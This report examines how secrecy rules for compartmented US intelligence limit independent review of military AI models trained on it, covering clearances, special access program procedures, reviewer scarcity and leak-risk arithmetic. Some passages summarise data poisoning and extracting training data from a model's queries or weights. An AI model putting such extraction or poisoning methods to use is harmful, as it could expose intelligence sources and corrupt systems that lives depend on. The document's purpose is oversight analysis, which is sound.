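# Compartmented Classified Training Data and Independent Review of Military AI Models

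## Why secrecy and independent review conflict in military model training

Armed forces collect more intelligence than their analysts can read, and the United States, at least, now plans to train AI models on it. Much of that intelligence is compartmented, so only people whom officials have approved by name may see it. Independent review is a common safeguard for systems on which lives depend. A competent person who did not build the system examines it and what went into it, and can reject it. Review conflicts with secrecy because secrecy depends on limiting how many people see a record, and review adds at least one more. A government can try to have both by clearing an outside auditor into the secret program, releasing summary statistics instead of the records, or running the reviewer's checks inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that releases results without showing the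 data. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, with some from Britain, and other countries may handle secrecy and review differently.

### Clearances, need-to-know and compartments

The US government sorts classified information into three main levels, which the broadcaster DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. A security clearance is an official finding that a person is trustworthy enough to hold information up to one of these levels. Under the need-to-know rule, a clearance holder must also need the information for an official task before getting access to it.

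Officials further restrict access to the most sensitive material. A compartment is a named body of secret information open only to people individually approved for it. Intelligence held this way is labeled Sensitive Compartmented Information. A special access program is a US program with stricter access limits than normal for its classification level. A person is "read in" to a compartment once security officers have approved them for it and briefed them on it. Two officers with the same top-secret clearance can be read into different compartments and have no right to discuss their work with each other.

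Compartmentation limits the damage any one leak can do. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, Erik German (2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company. Raymond gives the example of an Iraq analyst, who has no need to read reports from covert agents on Chinese military technology. If that analyst turns out to be a spy, the agents in China are still safe.

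### A hypothetical model

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an armed force fine-tunes an existing language model, meaning it trains the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The dataset holds 1,000,000 records from three compartments: intercepted messages, written reports on satellite images, and reports from human agents. One human source, an official in a foreign government, supplied 500 of the records. Forty people are read into all three compartments and may therefore see the whole dataset, though more may be read into any single compartment.

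The source's 500 reports make up one record in 2,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 records picked at random would have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one of them, and would have to read about 6,000 to raise that chance to 95%. So anyone who wants to check this source's contribution has to know which records came from it, and that is close to the most sensitive fact in the dataset.

### Where a second reviewer would look

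A training pipeline covers choosing and labelling data, training and testing a model, and releasing it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, divides an AI system's life into six stages, from planning to monitoring, and includes some form of testing or audit in each. A second reviewer is someone outside the training team who is competent to judge a change to the model or its data and has the power to block it. This reviewer would want to examine five points.

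Data selection comes first. The NSA warns that an attacker who can manipulate the training data can also manipulate the logic of the system. False data can also get in without an attacker. If the human source in the hypothetical case made up half of the reports to please a handler, the model would learn the false reports along with the true ones. The NSA recommends digital signatures on every revision of the data and an append-only log of changes, so that nobody can alter a record unnoticed. These tools let a reviewer establish who changed a record, but to judge whether it was true to begin with, the reviewer has to read it and know something about where it came from.

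Labels are the answers that the model should learn to give, such as that a convoy is military or that a message is a threat. An analyst supplies them, and the model will repeat the analyst's mistakes. To check a label, a reviewer has to look at the labeled record and form a second opinion.

The training settings are less secret. Engineers choose how many times training runs through the data, how much each example adjusts the model, and how much weight each source gets. A reviewer can examine most of these settings without opening a record, but cannot judge the source weights that way. Counting each of the 500 reports twenty times would raise the source's share of the training data from 0.05% to about 1%. A reviewer who finds "source group 7, weight 20" in a settings file cannot tell whether that weight is justified.

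To test the model, the team holds back some records from training, asks the model questions about them and scores the answers. A reviewer would ask whether the questions resemble real use and whether any test records also appeared in the training data. The held-back records come from the same compartments as the training data, so the test is equally secret.

Finally, an official decides whether to release the model. DoD (2025), the US Department of Defense's cybersecurity guide for AI systems, covers one such decision. If a team cannot fix serious security flaws before deployment, the authorising official can refuse the system, or can justify deploying it anyway and document the remaining risk. But the official works from evidence compiled by the data scientists and the cybersecurity team, so a refusal can rest only on what they examined.

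The guide also names seven groups that help keep data and models secure, including data scientists, lawyers and end users. None of them is assigned to check, from outside the team, whether the records are true and the labels correct. The closest to second reviewers are cybersecurity teams and privacy officers, who protect the data from theft and tampering and check that its use is lawful. For missions that involve compartmented intelligence, the department refers system owners to its existing policies and those of the intelligence agencies.

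A single review is also not enough. The NSA calls for new verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model. An intelligence model that takes in new reports every week would need a reviewer with standing access.

### Independence, competence and sight of the evidence

A second reviewer has to meet three requirements, and compartments put pressure on each of them.

Independence means having no stake in the model's success and no boss who has one. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that trusting AI companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. A military program that grades its own model has the same conflict. Yet the forty people in the hypothetical case are read in because the program needs them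 to collect the intelligence, analyse it, manage the compartments or train the model. A reviewer chosen from the forty may well come from outside the training team, but their own work would probably still depend on the model.

A competent reviewer must understand both machine learning and the intelligence. *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024), the AI directive of Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD), sets a similar requirement. Senior leaders who review the ethical risks of an AI system must draw on advice from suitably qualified and experienced personnel. People are read into a compartment because of their jobs, and few of those jobs involve training models. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German that perhaps 100 or 200 people in the US intelligence community care deeply about how to use language models without exposing secrets. This is a loose guess about interest rather than skill, but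 it suggests that the pool of competent reviewers is small.

Reviewers also need to see the records, labels, settings and test results on which their judgment depends, which conflicts directly with the need-to-know principle. The MOD accepts that security may rule out full visibility, and in that case asks for "alternative strategies for achieving sufficient understanding". It does not say there what those strategies might be.

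It is easy to find a reviewer who meets two of the requirements. A technically able member of the forty is competent and can see the material, but their independence is doubtful. An outside expert is independent and competent, but can see nothing until the program reads them in, which adds a forty-first person who knows. If the program keeps the expert out, the review depends on what the training team chooses to describe.

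Assigning a different reviewer to each compartment could miss faults that exist only in the combined data, though it would keep any reviewer from learning more than a third of the secrets. For example, if one rumour reached both an intercepted caller and the human source, it would enter the dataset twice, from two compartments, and the model could learn it as a fact with two independent confirmations. Each reviewer would see only one unremarkable record. Combining the data can also create new secrets, since an intercept and an agent's report that are harmless apart may together identify the agent. The DoD guide tells teams to plan for this risk, which security officers call aggregation.

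### Why the model itself may be secret

Reviewers might avoid the problem by testing only the finished model, not the records, depending on how much of the records the model retains.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each record, the training program compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired output more likely. The finished model does not store the records as files, but experiments on memorisation have shown that it can reproduce some of their content, and it is hard to predict which parts.

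*Securing Sensitive AI*, a blog post by the contractor Everforth ECS, describes two ways to extract information about a model's training data. An outsider who can only query the model may be able to use repeated queries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, or to reconstruct a rough version of a sensitive image. Someone who has the weights can also search them for traces of the training data, or for facts such as a hidden characteristic of a sensor. The firm concludes that a model trained on sensitive data inherits the data's classification.

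The NSA makes the narrower recommendation that an AI system's output should generally carry the same classification as its input data. This applies to the model's answers rather than its weights, but it still limits who can test the model, because testing is impossible for anyone who is not allowed to read the answers.

A blog post at Canisius University shows how even flagging classified information can disclose it. Suppose a model at the secret level sends its answers to a top-secret model for checking, and the top-secret model flags one as containing top-secret information. By the post's reasoning, that flag alone would make the lower model top secret, and technicians would have to take it offline and start cleaning the machines.

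A model does not automatically get the same protection as the records it was trained on. Decisions about which facts are secret, and at what level, belong to officials who hold what DoD's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) calls original classification authority. Such an official could decide that a model trained on a million records needs less protection because it retains only a faint trace of any one of them. But an official who is unsure has good reason to err on the side of secrecy, because too little protection could get a source killed, which is far worse than the inconvenience of too much.

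In the hypothetical case, the second reviewer, who has never opened a record, asks the model who has reported on a foreign missile program, and the model outputs a name. That name is secret, so the program would have to read the reviewer into all three compartments before the first question.

### Reading secrets and learning from them

Models already work with classified material, mostly through retrieval-augmented generation, which avoids this difficulty. The system searches a library of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them without any change to its weights. In the secure versions German describes, the Iraq analyst's library holds only documents for that analyst's tasks, and the system often erases questions and answers at the end of a session. Security officers can therefore still enforce need-to-know by controlling who opens which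 library. Training on the documents puts their content into the weights, leaving no separate library to restrict. Raymond says "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst then uses the same model.

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing crossing that line by letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a model would be trained on the data in data centres that the government has accredited to hold classified material. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. The Pentagon would first test how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial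 satellite images. The report was the first known sign that makers of large language models might train on classified data. Earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

The plan follows contracts worth up to $200 million each that the department signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to warfighting. In return, they could receive benchmark datasets and briefings on military operations and threats to support "iterative refinement" of their models. That wording could allow training, but it describes far less than handing over a million intelligence records. Much of the text is redacted, including all of a section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's 27 February 2026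 amendment on classified networks.

Anthropic's Claude had been one of the few language models approved for those networks, but the company refused to extend its contract to them without bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department turned to Anthropic's competitors. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

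The largest step came on 1 May 2026, when the department, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the eight were already on contract while others were still settling details. Their products may run on networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for more sensitive networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department's official release, states that the purpose is to "deploy" the companies' capabilities and does not mention training on the data in those networks.

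Congress has had trouble learning more. In a letter to Hegseth that July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms and an account of the department's internal testing of the models.

Later news concerns the use of AI models rather than their training. Vincent describes new "government-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, but lists the platform among the department's unclassified tools. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports an October pilot in which AI will help run the classification process. Such a system could read documents without being trained on them. None of these announcements confirms that anyone has trained a language model on classified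 records.

Hardware may be one reason for delay. Classified data centres are physically separate from ordinary ones, and companies cannot quickly convert commercial sites to classified use. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, describes a shortage of advanced chips that kept the CIA and the NSA from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. The White House had approved $9 billion to help the agencies catch up, but the money still needed approval from Congress. Agencies that lack the chips to run the newest models would presumably struggle to train them too.

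If the training goes ahead as the official described it, the companies' engineers, who know the models best, would hardly ever see the records. The intelligence officers who know the records would mostly have to rely on what the engineers told them about the model. This split between technical expertise and access to the evidence would exist even within the team, before anyone looked for an independent reviewer.

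## What the written rules allow a second reviewer to see

Under American rules, officials may give a second reviewer access to a secret program, and oversight is an accepted reason for doing so. But few people outside a program are guaranteed access, and the rules on special access programs do not require anyone to check training data.

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, governs classified information across the executive branch. It requires anyone given access to have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) sets a broad test for need-to-know. An official must determine that the person requires specific information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". Checking a military AI model would surely count as such a function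 once a law or a senior official had assigned it to somebody, so the need-to-know rule does not in itself exclude reviewers. But an official decides whether a particular person has a need-to-know, and a reviewer cannot claim it merely because the work is important.

The Pentagon applies the order to its own special access programs through a directive that sets policy, an instruction that sets procedures, and the manual, which gives the details. Intelligence agencies protect their compartments under separate rules issued by the Director of National Intelligence. A dataset with intercepts and agents' reports, like the one in the hypothetical case, might well fall under both systems, and a reviewer would then need approval under both. For simplicity, suppose the Pentagon's rules cover all three compartments.

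### Why the programs stay small

The executive order allows a special access program only where the number of people with access will ordinarily be reasonably small. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the directive that applies the order, reserves this protection for cases where a statute requires it, or where the threat to specific information is exceptional and normal security for its classification level is not enough. The directive also limits access to the minimum number of people necessary.

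Every additional reader is another person who could make a mistake or whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person read into the program has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. With forty people, the chance of at least one leak is about 3.9% a year. A forty-first raises it to 4.0%, which is a small increase to accept for a good reviewer. But inspectors, lawyers, auditors and congressional staff could all make the same case, and adding ten people instead of one would raise the risk to 4.9%. So officials have a reason to question each request, even when the person making it is trustworthy and the purpose is sound.

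### From nomination to access

The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), Instruction 5205.11, sets out how a person gains access to a special access program. Someone already read into the program must nominate the candidate and submit a request explaining why the candidate needs access. Under the department's manual, people cannot nominate themselves.

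Candidates normally must be US citizens, hold a final secret or top secret clearance, depending on the program, and be enrolled in continuous vetting, which keeps checking their background. They complete a screening questionnaire and become subject to random polygraph tests. Contractors and consultants also need an agreement that authorises access to special access programs.

A vetting official checks the file but cannot disqualify the candidate. Either a security officer or the program's government manager, depending on the questionnaire answers, then assesses the candidate's need-to-know. An access approval authority, who is a government employee, decides whether to admit the candidate. An approved candidate signs an agreement to protect the program's secrets and receives a briefing.

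If the authority finds too little need-to-know, its refusal is final and the candidate cannot appeal. The nominator may resubmit with more justification, but only to the same authority.

Under the manual, a machine-learning expert who lacks a final clearance could still gain access through a letter of compelling need, which describes the person's unique knowledge, the benefit to the program and why nobody else can do the job. This could widen the pool of competent reviewers. But justifying access by the benefit to the program is awkward when the person's job may be to reject the program's model.

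The Pentagon groups its special access programs under umbrellas, which contain compartments, which may contain sub-compartments. Under the Department of Defense's instruction, a person read in at one level also gets access to everything beneath it, unless the director of the Pentagon's Special Access Program Central Office makes an exception.

If the three compartments in the hypothetical case sat under one umbrella, a single approval at the top could give the reviewer access to the whole dataset. It would also give access to every other compartment under that umbrella, even those unrelated to the model. If the compartments sat under three umbrellas, the reviewer might need approval from three different authorities. If only the authority protecting the human source refused, the reviewer could read the intercepts and the satellite reports but not the source's 500 reports, and could not discover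 that a rumour in the intercepts had also come from the source.

### Programs for sharing and programs for keeping

Access is also harder to get for some types of program than for others. The Pentagon intends "joint force integration" programs to be shared across the services and combatant commands. "Strategic enabler" programs protect capabilities or information that it believes help the United States in strategic competition and require tighter limits on sharing.

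For a joint force integration program, the Department of Defense manual lets officials delegate approval to the lowest practical level. The approval authority also considers whether a candidate could help people in separate but related programs work together. A reviewer who compares records from three compartments could make a good argument on that ground. Officials may also accept a candidate's eligibility for one such program for another of the same sensitivity, though the candidate still needs a need-to-know for each.

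Strategic enabler programs offer none of these advantages. Officials may not consider a candidate's potential to connect programs, and eligibility does not carry over. Only a senior special access office or the program's own manager can approve access. A model trained on a country's most sensitive intelligence would probably fall under this stricter type. The manager responsible for the model could then be the one who decides whether a reviewer may examine it.

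### What nomination by insiders does to independence

There are good security reasons for making insiders nominate newcomers. The Pentagon does not acknowledge some programs, and outsiders cannot apply to join a program they have never heard of. An insider also knows what the work involves and can explain why it needs a particular person.

For a second reviewer, though, the rule lets the people under review influence who reviews them. Suppose five experts are qualified to check the model in the hypothetical case, and two are strict about doubtful sources while three are more relaxed. A program manager who wants to field the model on time would be tempted to nominate one of the three. That reviewer might be honest and competent, but the review would still be more lenient, on average, than one by an expert chosen at random. The program could also nominate no one, because the special access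 rules do not require it to find a reviewer for its training data.

This problem is limited because the nominator does not have to belong to the training team. An inspector who is already read in could nominate a colleague, and a senior official could order the program to nominate someone it did not choose. The approval authority may also be well outside the program. But these remedies depend on an official or inspector who knows about the program and cares enough to act.

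Insiders keep some influence over a reviewer's access after the reviewer arrives. Under the Department of Defense's manual, a program's security officer may suspend a person's access after consulting the approval authority. The reviewer can ask for reconsideration and normally receives a written explanation, unless a senior official certifies that providing one would do extraordinary damage to national security. Officials may also set a quota for the number of people in a program. Security staff and computer administrators count against it, so a reviewer could have to compete with them for a place.

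An outside consultant also needs a contract, and if the program pays for it, the consultant depends on the program for income as well as access.

### Routes for inspectors, auditors and Congress

The Department of Defense's instruction also provides for access, on different terms, by people whose work covers many programs and by people outside the Pentagon.

| Who | What they may see | How they get access |
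|---|---|---|
| Holders of designated posts | All of the Pentagon's special access programs | The deputy secretary approves the list of posts each year, and the central office's director approves the individuals |
| People with portfolio access | A group of programs, usually on one topic or mission | The director designates the portfolio and approves access |
| Staff of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency | Programs relevant to a specific project | An approval authority decides, usually after the director has consulted leaders of the defense committees |
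| Members of the defense and intelligence committees | Programs within their committee's jurisdiction, except waived ones | Committee membership authorises access |
| One staff member per party on each of those committees | The same programs | The committee's staff directors make the request and the director approves it |
| One staff member for each of the four party leaders in Congress | All special access programs | The leader nominates and the director approves |

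Access by post or by portfolio looks like the best fit for a second reviewer. If the Pentagon created a post for an AI reviewer and put it on the annual list, the holder would not need a separate nomination for every new model. They would also have standing access, which is necessary for reviewing a model that takes in new reports every week. But the holder could see every special access program in the department. Compartments exist to keep one person from seeing that much, and the holder would be among the most valuable recruits for a foreign intelligence service. A portfolio limited to programs that train AI models would be safer, though it would still bring together secrets that officials had deliberately kept apart.

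GAO staff are far more independent, since they work for Congress. But they get access for specific projects, so they would suit a periodic audit better than weekly checks. The GAO can recommend changes but cannot order the Pentagon to discard a dataset or withdraw a model.

Congress has considerable power over the Pentagon's budget but little room to bring in expertise. One staff member per party has to follow all the non-waived programs within a committee's jurisdiction. Lawmakers may not give their personal staff access, so a senator could not send a machine-learning engineer from their own office to look at the data.

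Even fewer people have access to waived programs. Section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the Pentagon to report its special access programs to Congress, but lets the defense secretary waive the normal reporting for a program when that reporting would harm national security. On each committee, only the chair, the senior member from the other party, the staff directors and one security manager may then have access. With two staff directors, that is five people. Anyone else needs the approval of the secretary or deputy secretary. If the model in the hypothetical case belonged to a waived program, these five would probably have to judge it from what program officials told them.

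The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent than most of its officials and must report to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. But section 408 of Title 5 lets the secretary stop an audit or investigation that requires access to certain sensitive matters, including intelligence and operational plans, if this is necessary to protect national security. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must then give reasons, so lawmakers at least learn of the refusal. When an approval authority turns down an ordinary nomination, the special access manual requires a record of the reason but no report to Congress.

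### Oversight without automatic need-to-know

From 2013 to 2024, the Pentagon's own overseers had a stronger claim to access. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs (SAPs)* (2013), the earlier version of the instruction, required officials to treat department employees with assigned audit, investigative, legal or other oversight duties as having a need-to-know if they met the security criteria.

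The same sentence granted access only when an approval authority found it necessary for the employee's responsibilities. An auditor no longer had to argue that auditing was a reason to know a secret, but an official could still decide that a particular audit did not require access. The clause also covered only department employees, so it did not help GAO staff or outside experts.

The 2024 instruction cancelled the earlier one and left out the clause. The 2024 directive and the 2025 manual also omit it, so the rule is no longer in the Pentagon's main texts on special access programs. An auditor must now meet the same need-to-know test as everyone else. If the approval authority is not convinced, the nominator has to return with a better argument.

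Other changes help reviewers a little. The 2013 instruction limited access to the minimum number of people needed to carry out the program, and an official could have cited that phrase to deny access to anyone who only checked the program. It also required each person to contribute "clearly and materially" to the program's execution or oversight. The Department of Defense's current directive drops both phrases and requires only that each person contribute to execution or oversight. Oversight remains a legitimate purpose, but it is no longer enough to establish need-to-know.

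The directive also requires the central office's director to run a special process for people who carry out audits, inspections, polygraph tests and searches for listening devices. The process gives them the level of information they need while limiting detailed briefings. This makes sense for an accountant checking a contractor's invoices, who may need to know how many hours an engineer worked but not what the engineer was building.

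A second reviewer could check digital signatures and source weights from the logs in the same way, without learning who the sources were. To judge whether a weight was justified, the reviewer would still need the reports themselves. Under the directive, the reviewer is to receive the information necessary for the duty. That wording could support a request for the reports, but it could also support an official who thought the logs were enough. The outcome would depend on how precisely the reviewer's duty had been written down before the dispute began.

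### What became of two-person integrity

Some security rules already require a second person. The US government's glossary for national security systems defines two-person integrity, in connection with cryptographic keys, as a system of storage and handling that prevents anyone from having access to the material alone. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must understand the task well enough to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures.

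The Pentagon's previous special access manual, from 2015, had a section on two-person integrity. Its 2025 replacement has no such section and does not define the term in its glossary. Couriers must still work in pairs when they carry top secret special access material, unless a security officer approves an exception. One courier is enough for secret material.

The manual also requires two people in some other situations without using the term. When accountable material (items that the program must track individually) is destroyed, two people who are read into the relevant programs must do it and both sign a certificate. Once a year, the person responsible for the tracking system counts these items with a "disinterested party", who must be read into the program but must not be the items' custodian or in the custodian's direct chain of supervision.

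The disinterested party is nearly as independent as a second reviewer needs to be, but their job is to make sure that nothing is missing. They check details such as each item's date, subject and number of pages. A fabricated report from the human source would pass this inspection if those details were correct.

These rules also fit paper better than training data. Electronic files do not have to be entered in the tracking system while they remain on an information system. If the program printed the source's 500 reports as top secret documents, two people would have to carry them to another building, a disinterested party would help count them every year, and two people would have to destroy them. If the reports stayed on an approved server, these rules would not stop one engineer working alone from changing half of their labels.

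The manual requires the computer system to have security controls that protect the integrity of data as well as its confidentiality. These controls may stop an intruder or record who made a change, but they would not necessarily stop an engineer whose job was to edit labels.

The Pentagon could build a rule for training data by combining two rules it already has. Two-person integrity requires each person to be able to recognise a mistake, but it does not ensure independence, since two engineers from the same team could satisfy it. The disinterested-party rule requires some independence but little competence. Under a combined rule, someone outside the team's chain of supervision who understood both the records and the model would have to approve each change.

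### Who can stop a program

The special access rules give some people outside a program the power to block its work, but for purposes other than checking training data.

The rules provide for outside review most clearly in security inspections. The Department of Defense's manual requires an external inspection at least every two years of areas such as personnel vetting, physical security and cybersecurity. An unsatisfactory rating immediately shuts down operations in the affected area until the facility fixes the problem. An outsider can therefore stop work when a program has lost track of its documents, but has no similar power when the documents are false.

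The central office can add special emphasis items to inspections across the department. It could presumably use them to require inspectors to check whether programs keep signed logs of changes to training data. Inspectors could do this without knowing much about the intelligence, but they would be much less suited to judging labels or sources.

Officials have another chance to refuse a secret capability before military commanders may plan operations with it. The Department of Defense calls this step apportionment in its instruction. The program's sponsor has to submit a written legal review, including a weapons review, and special access officials from across the department examine the request. The deputy secretary then approves or rejects it. If the Pentagon treated a secret AI model as such a capability, officials from outside the training team would have a real opportunity to stop it.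 But the instruction calls for information that helps commanders plan, a legal opinion and advice on who should authorise the capability's use, not for an independent check of a model's training data.

DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, adds a similar barrier for certain autonomous weapons, which senior officials must approve before formal development and again before fielding. It also requires testing, but it does not require a second person to approve each change to training data. A model that only helped analysts read intelligence would not normally be a weapon.

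### Whom a reviewer may tell

A reviewer whom the program overrules can take the complaint further, but only through approved channels. Under the Department of Defense's manual, people must report fraud, waste, abuse or corruption in a special access program through contacts that the special access security director provides, not through the ordinary hotlines for classified work. Reviewers do not need their managers' permission to report. But a dispute over the weight of one source might not fit any of those four categories, since a program can make a bad technical judgment without doing anything corrupt.

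Contractors and consultants face an extra restriction when they take concerns about a special access program to Congress. The Department of Defense's directive requires anyone who briefs lawmakers or their staff on such a program to notify the responsible special access offices, but contractors and consultants also need the central office director's approval before they provide any of the program's material. An outside expert working as a consultant would therefore need the Pentagon's approval before showing Congress the records that support a warning about a Pentagon model.

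## How many people could serve as the second reviewer

More than a million people hold US top secret clearances, but few of them meet the other requirements for a second reviewer. In a small program, most of the people who understand how the model is trained are the ones training it.

### Clearance holders

By law, the president must tell Congress each year how many people hold security clearances. The latest public count by clearance level appears to be in the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance process. In August 2022, ClearanceJobs (2022), a recruitment site for people with clearances, noted that ODNI had released nothing newer.

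| Level, 1 October 2019 | Eligible | In access |
|---|---|---|
| Top secret | 1,384,060 | 1,251,958 |
| Confidential or secret | 2,859,877 | 1,697,798 |
| Total | 4,243,937 | 2,949,756 |

Eligible people have passed the background check. Those "in access" have also had a briefing and may see classified material they need for their work.

Two later totals are not divided by clearance level. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) puts the national security population at about 5.4 million in October 2022, but that figure also covers people eligible for sensitive jobs. ClearanceJobs (2024) reported about 5.2 million eligible people and 2.4 million with access. The Performance Accountability Council, an interagency body that leads the reform of background checks, charts the Pentagon's own population in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The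 chart includes people who have left their jobs but remain eligible, and it leaves out the NSA and three other intelligence agencies, where many of the people fit to review an intelligence model probably work.

None of these counts shows how many people are read into any compartment. The reporting law, as reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 3104. Reports on security clearances*, lets the president treat "top secret or higher" as a single level, so a person with access to twenty compartments counts the same as a person with access to none. Secrecy may justify this, since a sudden rise in one compartment's membership could reveal an operation under way.

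Even the published totals are rough. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. ODNI asks agencies to enter the same figure, the number of people with clearances, in two fields, and five of the seven entered a different number in each.

### How long a new clearance takes

A program that finds a good reviewer without a clearance has to wait for that person to get one. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the fastest 90% of cases in the tier that includes top secret clearances took an average of 205 days from October to December 2025 and 148 days from January to March 2026. The council projected an average of 146 days for the following quarter, against a target of 75.

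Contractors wait longer than the government-wide averages suggest. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported 227 days for the fastest 90% of contractors' top secret cases at the end of 2025. For April to June 2026, it reported 243 days, including 126 to decide the case after the investigation had finished. The newer figure is an average of all cases, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the process has slowed. The government-wide averages are lower partly because, as ClearanceJobs points out, they include a very large number of military recruits. The contractor figure is therefore a better planning guide for a machine-learning expert from a university or a company.

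Joining an intelligence agency can take even longer. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, a page for job applicants, gives an average of nine to twelve months and says an existing clearance may not speed up the process.

Official figures for earlier years made the vetting process look faster than it was. GAO traced most of the error to the Pentagon's vetting agency, which was supposed to drop the slowest 10% of cases and average the rest. From 2020 to 2024 it also dropped the slowest cases within each phase. The figures also left out the time applicants spent filling in and correcting forms, which could add as many as 15 days. The agency has since corrected its method.

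If the hypothetical model's only reviewer resigned and the replacement was an uncleared contractor, the model would go through about 35 weekly updates during the average 243-day wait for a clearance. The program would then still have to get the new reviewer access to the three compartments.

### How many people understand model training

The Pentagon does not know how many AI specialists it has. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions required AI skills. It had written descriptions of AI jobs but had not marked those jobs in its personnel databases, and it had not assigned anyone to finish the task.

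The department later told GAO that it would code the jobs by September 2026 and complete the related guidance and appointments by March 2027. It said it needed more money to do so. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information, and GAO's recommendations remained open or only partly addressed.

The number of models that need a reviewer is also uncertain. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI activities excluded classified ones.

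Emily Harding's loose guess of 100 or 200 interested people in the intelligence community is therefore one of the few numbers available. If they all have top secret access, there is roughly one of them for every 6,000 to 12,500 people who had it in 2019. The comparison is crude, partly because the two figures are years apart, but it suggests that clearing more people in general would add few reviewers.

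### From forty people to one

Suppose six of the forty people in the hypothetical case can judge a training run, meaning they can examine the data, settings and test results and tell whether the model learned what it should. Five of the six built this model or manage the people who did, which leaves one candidate. An insider nominated that person for access, and a manager in the program writes their yearly appraisal.

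If an independent reviewer must be someone whose career the program does not control, the number of candidates falls to zero.

The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

| Change to the example | People with access | Competent people outside the team | Of these, people the program does not appraise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| The program reads in 40 more intelligence analysts | 80 | 1 | 0 |
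| Six more of the forty learn to judge a training run | 40 | 7 | 0 |
| Only three of the six competent people work on the model | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Three outside specialists gain access | 43 | 4 | 3 |

The number of possible reviewers depends mostly on how many of the people who can judge the model also built it. The size of the program matters little, since doubling it with analysts who cannot judge a training run adds no candidates. If the program had picked its five builders and managers at random from the forty, about five of the six competent people would, on average, have remained free to review the model. The overlap between builders and competent reviewers removes about four of those five. This overlap is hard to avoid because programs generally give machine-learning engineers access so that they can build something.

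Training more of the forty would help with competence, but the last column would stay at zero because they would all still work for the program. Only the outside specialists raise it above zero.

Those specialists could come from a standing pool of people who already hold top secret clearances and work for an office outside the programs they review. A pool would remove most of the wait, because the Pentagon takes about two days to accept a person whom another part of the department has already vetted, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Three specialists could also cover for one another during leave, whereas the review would stop if the lone candidate were away.

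The two days do not include approval for the compartments, which officials would still grant or deny case by case. Automated background checks can also cause delays. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors complained to officials that an unresolved alert about an employee can halt a move to a special access program, and that nobody can tell them how long the alert will take to clear.

A pool that served both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would face more uncertainty. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024) found no reliable data on how often agencies honour one another's vetting decisions. The pool might work well within the Pentagon but have difficulty getting a specialist into a CIA compartment.

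### The cost of more readers

Let p be the probability that any one reader leaks in a given year, and n the number of readers. If the readers act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, the invented value used earlier, adding the three specialists raises the yearly risk from 3.92% to 4.21%, a relative increase of about 7.3%. When p is very small, the formula gives nearly n times p, so the relative increase approaches 3/40, or 7.5%.

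The absolute increase in the chance of a leak is the better measure of the risk reviewers add, because it is the additional chance that a leak will happen. Three more readers would raise the chance of a leak by between 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points in both a program with five readers and a program with 400. The relative increase would be about 60% in the smaller program and less than 1% in the larger one. An official who objects to new readers may prefer the relative figure, which looks worst in the smallest programs.

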